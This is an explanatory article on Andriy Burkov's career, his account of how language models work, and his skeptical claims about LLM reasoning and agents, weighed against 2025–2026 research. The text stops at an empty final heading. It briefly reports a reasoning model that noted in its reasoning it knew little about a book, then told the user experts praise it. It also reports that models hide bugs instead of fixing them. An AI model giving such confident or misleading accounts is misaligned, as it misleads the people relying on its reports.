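# Andriy Burkov on AI doom and the hype around large language models

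## Burkov's career, books and account of how language models work

Andriy Burkov is a machine learning engineer and author in Quebec City. He is best known for *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book*, a short textbook from 2019, and for blunt posts on LinkedIn and X criticizing inflated claims about artificial intelligence. Most of those claims now concern large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. LLMs are neural networks trained on huge text collections to predict the next piece of text, then usually trained further to follow instructions. Burkov builds products with these models and has written a book on how to make one. He thinks the people who sell them promise far too much, and that a dangerous machine intelligence is nowhere near.

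Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions vary. Existential risk from AI, informally "AI doom", is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects.

### Career

Burkov earned a master's degree in computer science at Sevastopol State University in Crimea. In *Andriy Burkov, Author of The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book*, a Leanpub interview recorded in February 2019, he recalled that the city had no electricity for three of his student years. He did his mathematics by candlelight and booked the computer lab by the hour. He also ran a web portal with weather, horoscopes and chat, which closed after the dot-com crash. In 2005 he moved to Quebec City, found that his French was too weak for a job in IT, and went back to university.

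He joined Brahim Chaib-draa's multi-agent systems laboratory at Université Laval. In textbooks, an agent is a system that perceives its environment and chooses actions to reach a goal. A multi-agent system has several agents whose actions affect one another's results. Companies now use "agent" for an LLM that calls software tools over many steps, and Burkov draws partly on this background when he judges those products. His main doctoral result was an algorithm that computes Nash equilibria in repeated games. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Repetition matters because players can punish a cheat in later rounds, which is impossible in a single-round game.

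Fujitsu hired him while he was still a doctoral student, for a planned innovation centre in Quebec City. The centre was slow to appear, and after two years he started looking for another job. In about 2013 he joined WANTED Analytics, a local firm of some 30 people that collected job advertisements from the web and sold analyses of them to employers. CEB, an American consultancy, bought WANTED, and Gartner then bought CEB. Around 2023 Gartner sold the business as a separate company, TalentNeuron, where Burkov was machine learning lead in March 2025. "I changed four companies without changing my chair," he said that month in the Super Data Science Podcast's *LLMs and Agents Are Overhyped, with Dr. Andriy Burkov* (2025).

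The work is unglamorous language processing. Between 35,000 and 40,000 scripts download job postings, and for most of his time there Burkov's team processed the postings once they were in the database. The team had to work out that "JS" and "JavaScript" are one skill, and that an advertisement asking for someone who can "excel in Word" mentions Word as a skill but not Excel. From about 2018 they did some of this with BERT, an early Google language model that can classify text but not hold a conversation. So Burkov had been using the technology behind ChatGPT on real data for several years before ChatGPT came out.

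### Three books and an audience

In the autumn of 2018, Burkov noticed that he owned about half a dozen machine learning books and had finished none of them. He complained on LinkedIn that such books were too thick, and said that if he ever wrote one, it would have a hundred pages. He had no plan to write one. The post got about 1,000 likes and several hundred comments, many from people who said it was impossible. He then wrote the book, his first, in about three months.

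He put the chapters online as he finished them, and about 60 readers sent corrections and suggestions. He sold the book on a principle he calls "read first, buy later," under which anyone may read the full text and only those who find it useful should pay. About a month after its release, he told Leanpub that he estimated it had been read more than 10,000 times. That pleased him more than his doctoral thesis, which he thought perhaps a dozen people would really read.

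Burkov's *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book* starts with notation and basic statistics, explains five standard algorithms (linear regression is the simplest, support vector machines probably the hardest), then covers neural networks, clustering, and how to prepare data and measure errors. It includes the equations. Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google and co-author of the best-known AI textbook, praised the choice of topics and called the book a solid introduction for readers who understand that these are "the first 100 (or actually 150) pages you will read, not the last". The table of contents has no entry for the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's LLMs, which suggests how quickly the field changed after 2019.

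*Machine Learning Engineering*, a pandemic project about applying machine learning to real business problems, followed in 2020. Burkov doesn't count it as part of the series, which he calls "a duology with a spin-off". The second book of the duology is *The Hundred-Page Language Models Book*, which is 158 pages long and took nine months. His own company, True Positive, published it in January 2025. Readers build three kinds of language model in Python, including a transformer written from scratch. A course version adds quizzes, exercises and about three hours of video. In Leanpub's *Andriy Burkov, Author of The Hundred-Page Language Models Book*, Burkov pitches the course by saying that some employers would rather pay for a course than for staff to sit at home in pyjamas with a book.

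Burkov had about 80,000 followers on LinkedIn in February 2019, and by March 2025 his AI newsletter there had nearly 900,000 subscribers. He also publishes *True Positive Weekly*, a collection of links on Substack, which was still appearing in June 2026. Recent issues listed on Reletter include guides to designing AI agents, so he evidently expects his readers to build agents regardless of what he says. He told the Super Data Science Podcast that he filters himself on LinkedIn and that anyone who wants the unfiltered version should read him on X.

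### From counting words to transformers

Burkov's 2025 book begins with machine learning in general, then covers older and simpler language models, recurrent networks and transformers, reaching LLMs only in the fifth of six chapters. The order is good because each method fixes a fault in the one before.

In machine learning, a person supplies examples instead of writing the rules as they would in ordinary programming. A procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a formula (its parameters) until the outputs come close to the right answers. To train a spam filter, somebody has to label each example email "spam" or "not spam". A language model needs no such labelling, because the right answer at every point in a document is the next word.

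The simplest way to predict that word is to count. Take a large collection of text and, for each short run of words, record what follows it. In the example Burkov gave the Super Data Science Podcast, "she rides a" is followed by "horse" 100 times and by "car" 70 times. If those are the only two continuations, the estimated probability of "horse" is

100 / (100 + 70) ≈ 0.59

and that of "car" is 0.41. A program that always takes the likeliest word will write "she rides a horse". One that draws at random in proportion to the counts will write "car" about two times in five. Burkov notes that phone keyboards still suggest words this way, because counting over a very short context is quick and works well.

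The table fails completely over a long context. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000⁵ five-word sequences, or about 3 × 10²³. Burkov puts the training text of a typical 2025 model at 15 to 20 trillion tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. Even a collection of 20 trillion words in which no five-word sequence occurred twice would cover less than one ten-billionth of the possibilities. Most of the rest are gibberish, but a great many are good English, and the table has no data for them. Burkov wants a model that can use a thousand words of context to predict the next one, and the number of possible thousand-word contexts has about 4,700 digits.

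A bigger table wouldn't help much anyway, because each row is separate from the others. Seeing "she rides a" ten thousand times doesn't improve the prediction of what follows "he rides a".

Neural networks avoid this by replacing the table with a calculation. Each token is represented by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training moves the embeddings of tokens that appear in similar contexts closer together. Since "she" and "he" end up close together, most of what the network learns about one also applies to the other. The network combines the embeddings of the context and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If "horse" scores 0.36 higher than "car" and every other token scores very low, the probabilities are 59% and 41%, as in the table, but the network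 doesn't store a row for "she rides a".

A recurrent network, the subject of the book's third chapter, does this one token at a time. It keeps a summary of the text so far as a fixed-length list of numbers and updates that list with the same formula at every step. The formula stays the same size however long the text is, which avoids the exploding table. The summary is the weak point, because details from early in the text can get lost. In "She took the saddle down from the wall, crossed the yard, and now she rides a", the useful clue is "saddle", which has to remain in the list through a dozen updates while the list also holds everything else. The steps also have to run in sequence, so training is slow.

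The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, drops the running summary and relies mainly on an operation called attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To predict what follows the final "a", it compares the query at that position with the keys of all the earlier tokens, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. If "saddle" gets a large weight, it feeds directly into the prediction, however far back it is. A transformer repeats this in each layer, and during training it can process all the positions in a text at once, which suits graphics chips (GPUs). For a thousand tokens, one round of attention needs about half a million comparisons, which a computer can do, whereas nobody could ever fill a table with a 4,700-digit number of rows.

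A table of counts has blanks where it has no data, but the network that replaces it gives probabilities for the next token after any input, including a question about a book published after its training ended. This lets a model handle sentences nobody has written before. It is also one source of hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no support in the model's sources. Burkov distinguishes tasks that resemble the training material ("in distribution") from tasks that don't ("out of distribution"). His most disputed claim concerns whether a next-token predictor can reason about the second kind.

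### How an LLM is trained

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The network predicts the next token over trillions of tokens, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts its parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Burkov says the resulting model can't talk yet. It only continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question.

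Fine-tuning turns the pretrained model into one that answers users. Developers continue the training on examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good replies, or long exchanges in which a programmer and an assistant fix a bug together. The method is the same, but the developers use much less text, of much higher quality. Good examples have to come from people who know the subject, and Burkov guessed in March 2025 that the leading American companies had spent billions on such examples.

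In reinforcement learning, a model produces several attempts at a problem, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Burkov's example is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. As he described the method on the Super Data Science Podcast, software scored the attempts, so no expert had to review them. If the known answer to a mathematics problem is 42, an attempt that ends in 42 scores one and any other scores zero. For programming, developers can delete one component of an existing project, have the model rewrite it, and check whether the whole project compiles. Burkov called DeepSeek's work probably the most important event in language models since ChatGPT, mainly because the company published its method and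 so gave away an advantage that had cost its rivals a fortune.

This last stage trains the model to reach a result that passes a check, whereas pre-training and fine-tuning train it to match text that somebody supplied. The steps leading to the result need not resemble anything a person wrote.

R1 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Burkov refuses to call such models open source. He compares the parameters to a finished program without its source code, since nobody can reproduce the model without its training data, which usually stays secret. This matters to users because, without the data, they can't tell which tasks are in distribution.

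### Neither magic nor conscious

A podcast host who interviewed Burkov in 2025 summarised his view that the mathematics of language models is fairly simple, their scale is more than people can picture, and they involve neither magic nor consciousness. The same model that produces rubbish when trained on a handful of documents produces good prose when given enough data and money, and readers start to feel that someone is talking to them.

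Burkov is right about the mathematics. The operations are mostly multiplication and addition, and a reader with a laptop and some Python can code a small transformer by following his book. But this isn't enough to support his conclusion about consciousness, because the simplicity of the parts doesn't settle what a very large arrangement of them can do. A single brain cell isn't conscious either. Burkov told the Super Data Science Podcast that if humans are conscious, something in nature must have changed since their ancestors, which suggests he doesn't think mechanism alone rules consciousness out. His account does undercut the popular inference that a system that talks fluently must have a mind. Human writing is full of people describing their feelings, so a system trained to continue it will describe feelings too, whether or not it has any.

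Even so, Burkov considers LLMs the greatest technical advance since the personal computer, according to the same host, and the publisher's description of his 2025 book makes the same comparison. His own job gives him reasons for this view. His team once had to label examples by hand in each new language, including Chinese, Japanese and Russian, before software could extract the salary from a job posting. By 2025 they could reuse their existing labels from other languages, because the newer models carry over what they have learned from one language to the next. He said he would have called that crazy ten years earlier.

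## The claim that language models do not reason beyond their training data

On 18 August 2024 Burkov complained on X that people were still arguing about whether LLMs can reason. He wrote that anyone who had worked with the models over the previous two years would know that "they're obviously pattern-matching machines". By April 2025 he had a fuller and slightly more generous view, saying that a model can apply a method it learned in training to a similar problem but can't do what its data did not contain.

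In Pondering AI's *LLMs Are Useful Liars with Andriy Burkov*, Burkov compares LLMs to a program that sorts photographs of animals. He says that if the program is never given pictures of one species, it will get that species wrong every time, even with the right name on its list of answers. He expects the same of LLMs that write code. Over one weekend he used an LLM to build a working application for translators, with login and billing. But he bets that an LLM would do badly at writing a driver for some obscure piece of hardware, because low-level code is rarely online. And someone who wants software to extract molecules that nobody else has ever studied would have to spell out the algorithm line by line, and might as well write it in Python.

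Burkov claims that LLMs only predict the next token, that they can't produce results that go beyond their training data, and that they "don't know what they don't know", so they can't tell when not to answer. The claim about tokens is true, but much less follows from it than he thinks. The claim about new results was reasonable in 2024 but is very hard to defend now. His claim about self-knowledge is mostly right about how models behave and partly wrong about why.

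Calling what language models do "pattern matching" doesn't settle whether they can reason beyond their training data. It is more useful to ask how far the patterns they learn apply beyond that data. A great deal of paid work is also pattern matching, as when a programmer remembers how a better programmer solved a similar problem and adapts the solution, or a technician reads the error light on a thermostat. *Against LLM reductionism* lists other versions of the same dismissal, including the idea that LLMs just look up answers in a massive table. That idea is plainly wrong, as Burkov's own book explains, because a neural network can handle sentences nobody has written, for which a table would have no entries.

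### How a potato becomes a tomato

Burkov traces hallucination to the way a model writes, one token at a time. Suppose someone asks for a summary of an article about potatoes. Each new token depends on both the article and the summary so far. If the article makes "potato" likely and the sentence so far makes "tomato" just as likely, the software picks one at random. If it picks "tomato", the model can't go back and erase the word, and every later token depends on it, so the summary continues about tomatoes.

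Burkov says reasoning models do better because they write a long working text, which he calls a buffer, before the answer. The model can fill the buffer with facts from the article and several draft sentences, and the final summary then depends on those too. For example, if "potato" and "tomato" are the only candidate words and have equal scores, each has a 50% chance. If the buffer raises the score of "potato" by 3, the odds become e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, and the chance of "tomato" drops to about 5%.

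Extra reasoning doesn't fix every error. A document from a very unusual field contains words and sequences that were rare in training, so a model summarizing it has to represent them using parameters that training barely adjusted. The summary can then contain errors anywhere, and nobody can predict where.

This explanation is good, but Burkov's claim that a model starting a summary doesn't know where it will end is too simple. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined the internal activity of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activity representing "rabbit" had appeared before the model produced the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed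 this activity, the line ended in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green" instead, the line ended in "green".

A language model outputs one token at a time, but the computation behind a token can prepare for a word several tokens later. The evidence is patchy, since the team's method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, one clear case is enough to show that next-token prediction can involve planning further ahead.

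### What models know about their own ignorance

In early 2025 Burkov asked o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, whether his newest book was any good. The book had just come out, so the training data could hardly have covered it. He told the Super Data Science Podcast that, according to the model's reasoning text, the book seemed to be new, there wasn't much information about it, and his reputation made a favourable answer a reasonable guess. The final answer was that experts and readers praise the book, with no mention of guessing.

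Burkov takes this as evidence that an LLM can't separate what it is sure of from what it is making up. But the reasoning text included a plain statement of the gap, which didn't carry over into the answer. That is a different fault and probably an easier one to fix.

His other example is funnier. A Chinese company had trained its models to say "I don't know" about obscure people, by giving them examples with made-up names. Burkov asked one of these models who Andriy Burkov was, and it replied that it had never heard of him. He then asked who wrote *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book*, and it gave his name. (Other chatbots have informed him that he is a Ukrainian footballer.)

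Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that could produce mistakes of both kinds. By default, a question about a person activates a circuit that leads to "I don't know". A familiar name activates other features, which switch this default off. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to guess for Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. It can make mistakes when it recognizes the name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he did not write. A question about Burkov's brand-new book is a similar case, though o3-mini is another company's model and may work differently.

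Burkov told Pondering AI that there is "no way" for a model to tell which questions it should answer. That claim is too strong, because Claude 3.5 Haiku had a detector for this in 2025, although it didn't work very well.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues argue that developers don't train models to use such detectors properly in large part because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance, so developers who chase high scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues would rather have each benchmark announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three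 points. A model that is 90% sure then gains 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 50% sure loses a point on average.

The same paper supports Burkov on where many errors come from. Some facts, such as the birthdays of ordinary people, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. By the paper's argument, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. This is close to what Burkov says about thin data. The difference is that a model can get a birthday wrong only if it answers, and developers have a lot of influence over whether it does.

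Burkov noticed that older models backed down when he corrected them, even if the new answer was also false, whereas newer reasoning models often defend the mistake with more false claims.

Burkov's remedy at TalentNeuron was to keep the LLM from writing the answer. When a recruiter asks the company's chatbot what a nurse earns in San Francisco, an LLM turns the question into an occupation code and a location. Ordinary software then fetches the salary from a database and inserts it into a sentence that a person wrote in advance. The recruiter also sees how the system interpreted the question. The number may be wrong if the underlying job data are poor, but the chatbot can't invent it. The chatbot can answer only the kinds of question somebody prepared a sentence for, which is fine for salaries but unworkable for a general assistant.

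### Training on results

One of Burkov's experiments is hard to reconcile with his 2024 post. He used DeepSeek's method to train a version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, until it solved about 90% of school-level maths problems. That version has only 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards.

The method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of the reinforcement learning described earlier. It compares the score of each attempt at a problem with the scores of the whole group of attempts:

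advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If the model makes eight attempts and two are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, but limits how much the model can change in one step. Older methods needed a second network to estimate an attempt's expected score, while this one uses the group average instead.

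The model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities now reflect what has led to correct answers. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that models trained this way "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans", such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. "It only predicts tokens" was always a weak argument about a model's ability, and for models trained with GRPO it only describes the output format.

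In early 2025, Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, was annoyed by critics who had called LLMs a dead end and then, when reasoning models did well, said that these weren't really LLMs. He replied that DeepSeek's R1 has no separate module for logic and is the same kind of next-token predictor they had been criticising. He wasn't writing about Burkov, who has never claimed that R1 is anything other than a next-token predictor.

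Sanfilippo also notes that as few as 1,000 worked examples can be enough to get complex reasoning out of a pretrained model, which suggests that most of the ability was there already. GRPO also suggests this, because a model learns nothing from a problem if all eight of its attempts fail and get the same score. It must be able to produce a solution occasionally before training can reinforce it. Sanfilippo concludes that predicting text teaches a model to reason. Burkov could accept these facts and still conclude that the reasoning came from the data. Results on school maths can't settle the disagreement, because the web is full of school maths.

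A study that Slashdot covered in August 2025 is better evidence for Burkov. The researchers trained small models from scratch on simple manipulations of letters, so they knew exactly what the data contained, and then changed the tasks slightly. The models' written-out reasoning failed, and the researchers called the apparent gains from such reasoning "largely a brittle mirage". Users of commercial models can't run this experiment because they don't have the training data. But a small model trained only on letter puzzles has learned very little that it can use when the puzzle changes. A model trained on trillions of tokens has learned much more, and people can find out how it handles an unfamiliar problem only by testing it on one.

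### Burkov's test case

In April 2025 Burkov asked for one example of an LLM writing a paper that solves a research problem, and named computational game theory. The challenge was fair, and he would be a competent judge, since his doctorate was in multi-agent systems, a field that draws heavily on game theory. By the autumn of 2026 there were several candidates.

One of them concerns Nash equilibria. Computing an exact equilibrium of a large two-player game is probably intractable, so researchers look for approximate ones. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an ε-approximate equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching. A simple method achieves ε = 1/2. It starts with any strategy for Ann, finds Bob's best reply to it, and then finds Ann's best reply to Bob's strategy. Ann tosses a coin to choose between her two strategies, while Bob keeps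 his. Ann plays her best reply half the time, so she can gain at most 1/2 by switching. Bob's strategy is the best reply to Ann's first strategy, which she plays half the time, so he can also gain at most 1/2.

Better methods lowered ε to 0.382, then 0.364, then 0.3393, where it stayed for fifteen years until another team reached 1/3. On some games, the last two methods do no better than these values, so a sharper analysis of them couldn't help, and further progress needed a new algorithm. Li and Li (2026) reached about 0.3095 in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposed and refined the candidate algorithms and developed the proof.

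Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, used GPT-5.6 Sol to show that no algorithm for finding approximate equilibria can be much faster than a known one, assuming two conjectures that are standard in the field. For a game with N actions per player and an allowed error of ε, that algorithm takes roughly N raised to the power (log N)/ε² steps. Earlier hardness proofs only reached an exponent of (log N)/ε, which is a hundred times smaller when ε = 0.01. Those proofs translated another hard problem into a game by splitting it into blocks of the same size for both players. The new proof closes nearly all of the gap by giving one player large blocks and the other small ones, and by describing the large blocks with a compact code to limit the number of actions.

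If Burkov insists that the LLM also write the paper, a example from fair division comes closer to meeting his requirement. *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026) is about dividing a cake so that each person gets a single piece and nobody envies anyone else's by more than a small amount. Codex and Anthropic's Claude developed the proofs and wrote most of the manuscript. The human researchers organised the work, suggested ideas and stopped unproductive approaches.

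So Burkov has his example, although people guided the models. How much that guidance matters varies from paper to paper. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (2026) uses a standard measure of fairness called the maximin share, which is what you could guarantee yourself by sorting the goods into one bundle per person and then taking the worst bundle. The aim is to give everyone a fixed fraction of that share without giving anyone a reason to lie about what they want. OpenAI's models drafted a proof for 1/7. The researchers saw that the argument fitted into a more general framework and used it to reach 2/13. They gave the new ideas to GPT-6 Pro, which found 1/6, the best that this mechanism and analysis allow. It is hard, and perhaps impossible, to say who solved the problem.

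*Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents* (2026) is the best evidence for Burkov's claim. It proves a conjecture about maximin shares (MMS) with help from two of OpenAI's models. The models had tried for many hours to prove the results without the researchers' new ideas, and failed.

Other results from 2026 make it unlikely that the new part always came from the humans. In February, eleven mathematicians set AI systems ten problems from their own unpublished work, under the name First Proof. None of the problems had appeared online, according to Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. This isn't a clean test, because OpenAI's models had feedback from experts that week even though the rules forbade human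 mathematical help.

The unit distance problem is a more convincing example. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine (2026) called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and noted that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians improved on the result within weeks, but nobody had found a counterexample in the previous eighty years.

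Burkov could still reply that the models only carried known methods over to new problems, as he said they could. The ideas in the counterexample came from existing mathematics, and Codex built its algorithm from published parts, including two ways of mixing strategies and an older optimisation method.

But nearly all human mathematics also combines existing ideas, and a doctoral student who got below 1/3 using published parts would have a very good thesis. If "beyond the training data" excludes anything that someone could assemble from that data, the claim no longer predicts which problems a model will fail on, which was the reason to care about it. Burkov's warning that an LLM couldn't write a driver for obscure hardware was a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

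His practical advice has held up better. He told Pondering AI that anyone using an LLM to prove a theorem should be a scientist in the field, so that they can see where the proof goes wrong. The researchers behind the 1/6 result checked every argument by hand. Those behind the cake-cutting paper had other AI systems do much of the checking, which also wrote a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Even with these systems, the case of six people sharing the cake remained unsolved.

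## The claim that AI agents are too unreliable to do people's work

Before his March 2025 interview on the Super Data Science Podcast, Burkov emailed the host, Jon Krohn, that AI agents "won't fly", meaning that they would never work in real life. This view was unfashionable, as Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had just declared 2025 the year of AI agents. Burkov was milder in the interview and accepted that agents would do well at a few narrow jobs, such as searching the web and summarising what they find.

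The claim as the email stated it turned out to be wrong. The milder claim, that agents are too unreliable to do most people's work unsupervised, still held in late 2026, but the number of exceptions was growing fast.

### An LLM with a job title

Burkov objects to the word "agent". He told Pondering AI that an agent in the textbook sense, which he takes from Russell and Norvig, has a goal because somebody optimised it for its environment. He says companies instead sell an ordinary LLM with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) telling it that it is a helpful agent and may use a search engine or a calculator. People are impressed that it can state its goal in new words when asked, but rewording text is what LLMs do.

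Burkov is right that a prompt doesn't optimise anything, but reinforcement learning does. A model rewarded for code that runs fits the textbook definition of an agent fairly well, at least on projects similar to those it was trained on. Where the goal came from also matters little to a customer, just as it matters little whether an accountant does the books because the boss asked.

Burkov also objects that users can't tell which tasks resemble the training data. He expects an agent to handle a daily news digest, and perhaps a hotel booking, because the web is full of news and of code for booking systems. But if a company needs a replacement tractor part, and the new supplier describes it differently and makes it from a slightly different material, he gives a "99.99999% guarantee" that the agent will buy a part for a BMW or a Mercedes. He is equally pessimistic about agents on a company's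 internal network, because they have never seen its old payroll software or out-of-date documents.

However, gaps in training data matter less for an agent that can look things up than for a chatbot that can't. An agent whose model was trained on little text about tractors can open the manufacturer's parts catalogue. Burkov himself recommends a form of this called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input with the question. His rough guess is that models hallucinate 20 to 30% of the time when answering from memory and 1 or 2% when answering from retrieved documents.

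Burkov points out that when RAG restricts a model to answering from a document, the model may leave out something it could have supplied from training. He suggests showing users answers with and without that restriction and letting them decide how much risk they can take.

The part of this objection that has held up best is about testing. A company tests an agent on cases its own staff thought up, and everything works. Then customers bring cases that nobody anticipated. When the agent fails, the company doesn't know whether a couple of extra training examples would fix the problem or whether no number would.

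### Twenty-five black boxes

To debug an ordinary program, a programmer pauses it at a chosen line, then runs it one step at a time and watches the values change. This is much harder with many programs, because the others keep running while the programmer examines one. Burkov asks his listeners to imagine 25 programs running at once. If each is an LLM, there is no line of code to stop at, because the behaviour comes from billions of parameters.

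Burkov's doctorate gives him more authority on this argument than on his others. He says the designer of a multi-agent system needs complete control over every agent. With that control, the designer can set a schedule and a format for messages, and notice when a message looks abnormal.

Engineers have some of that control with LLMs. They can use software to make the agents take turns, and they can save and read the agents' messages, so they can often find out which agent first passed on a false figure. Finding out why is much harder. They can change the prompt, retrain the model or add a check, but they can't correct a faulty line of code.

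Employers can't trace and fix the cause of an accountant's mistakes either, so they have a second person approve large payments. Burkov makes a similar comparison, with doors that open only when two people turn two keys, and says agents would have to be about as reliable as humans before anyone could build on them this way. That standard is reasonable, and it doesn't require anyone to see inside the model.

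### Fifteen per cent, many times over

Burkov's argument about accumulating errors was originally about software his own team was building. The system starts from a company's home page, finds the careers section, recognises the list of vacancies and writes rules for extracting each job's title and location. Such a system may need a model to make 15 separate decisions. With a 15% error at each step, he said, the chance of success tends to zero very fast.

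If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. This probability falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps.

| Success per step | All of 3 steps | All of 15 steps | Steps until success falls to one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 61% | 9% | about 4 |
| 99% | 97% | 86% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.5% | about 693 |

The table supports Burkov if agents stay at 85%. But it also shows that going from 99% to 99.5%, which looks trivial on a test of single steps, doubles the length of task that a model can finish half the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that scores on short tests can therefore seem to stall while the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially.

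In their experiments, they gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. They then named one word per turn, and the model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best of the first group, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 answering without written reasoning, was more likely than not to have made a mistake.

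Individual turns also became less accurate as the task went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of the conversation. The more wrong totals a model had in its record, the more often it went wrong at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. This is worse than Burkov's arithmetic suggests, and the same problem might arise when an agent works from another agent's mistakes.

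Reasoning models largely escaped the problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In another test, models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps while getting at least 80% of the totals right, against 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. By the formula above, 80% success over 2,176 steps means about one error in 10,000 steps. But adding numbers, which a pocket calculator does better, is very different from office work, and real jobs don't come with the plan already written.

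Both the formula and these experiments count a task as failed after a single mistake, whereas real work is often more forgiving. Suppose an agent has an 85% chance at each of 15 steps, but a test catches every failure and allows one more try with the same odds. Each step now succeeds with probability

1 − 0.15² = 0.9775

and the whole task succeeds 71% of the time instead of 9%. A third try raises that to 95%.

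Programming suits this approach because a compiler or a set of tests can report many errors within seconds. Someone who orders the wrong tractor part finds out only when it arrives and doesn't fit. So the cost and speed of checking matter at least as much as the training data when a company decides which tasks to give an agent.

Burkov recommends building a prototype entirely from LLM calls, finding the weakest one, and replacing it with a model trained for that one decision. He mentions error rates of 30%, 25% and 40% as examples that nobody would tolerate in production. Three steps in a row with those error rates would all succeed only 32% of the time. Replacing the worst step with a model that is right 99% of the time raises this to 52%, and the team can then work on the next worst.

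By March 2025 his team's system could fully handle at least half of the websites, and engineers dealt with the rest by hand. The system, which a vendor would call an agent, visits sites it has never seen, navigates them and does work that programmers used to do.

### Sentences written in advance

Burkov's safest design is the TalentNeuron chatbot, which answers with prepared sentences and figures from a database. He says the company uses LLMs "to understand, but not to inform".

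This works because the chatbot has a closed domain: its designers know every kind of question it has to answer. A salary question always needs an occupation and a place. With 1,000 occupations and 500 cities, one sentence with blanks for both would cover half a million questions. The chatbot gives the same salary figures as the ordinary menus on the company's platform.

But nobody can prepare a sentence for "Which of our offices should hire nurses first, and why?", because the answer needs a comparison and an argument. Agents are attractive mainly because they might do things nobody listed in advance.

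An agent would still benefit from one part of the design, showing users how the system understood them. An LLM can choose an action, ordinary software can carry it out, and a person can see the choice before anything irreversible happens. If the agent had to display "brake disc, BMW 3 Series" before placing the order, the tractor owner would notice the mistake.

### Programmers

In early 2025, good evidence supported Burkov's pessimism about coding agents. That January, the startup Answer.AI published a test of Devin, a heavily promoted agent that was supposed to work like a software engineer. Devin completed three of 20 tasks. In *The Post-Developer Era*, Comeau quotes one of the testers, Isaac Flath, who kept changing more of the agent's work until he would have been better off starting from scratch. Comeau observed that every AI success story he could find still relied on skilled human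 developers.

Burkov agrees. As with theorems, he thinks experts benefit most, because an experienced programmer can see when a model has hidden a bug instead of fixing it and can reject the patch. Anyone who accepts every change gets an application that more or less works but is so badly made that it's easier to rewrite than improve.

Burkov's weekend translation app is an example of an expert benefiting. He had been translating his own book from English into French by pasting three or four paragraphs at a time into an LLM, because it made mistakes when given a whole chapter. The app sends each batch to a model, checks the translation and shows it to him to correct. Before building it, he didn't know whether the project would save time or waste it.

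A year later the agents were much better. In February 2026, *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reported that software engineers at major technology companies said they had stopped writing code. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents never work in real life. It doesn't refute Burkov's advice about expertise, because professional engineers know what good code looks like.

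### Longer work

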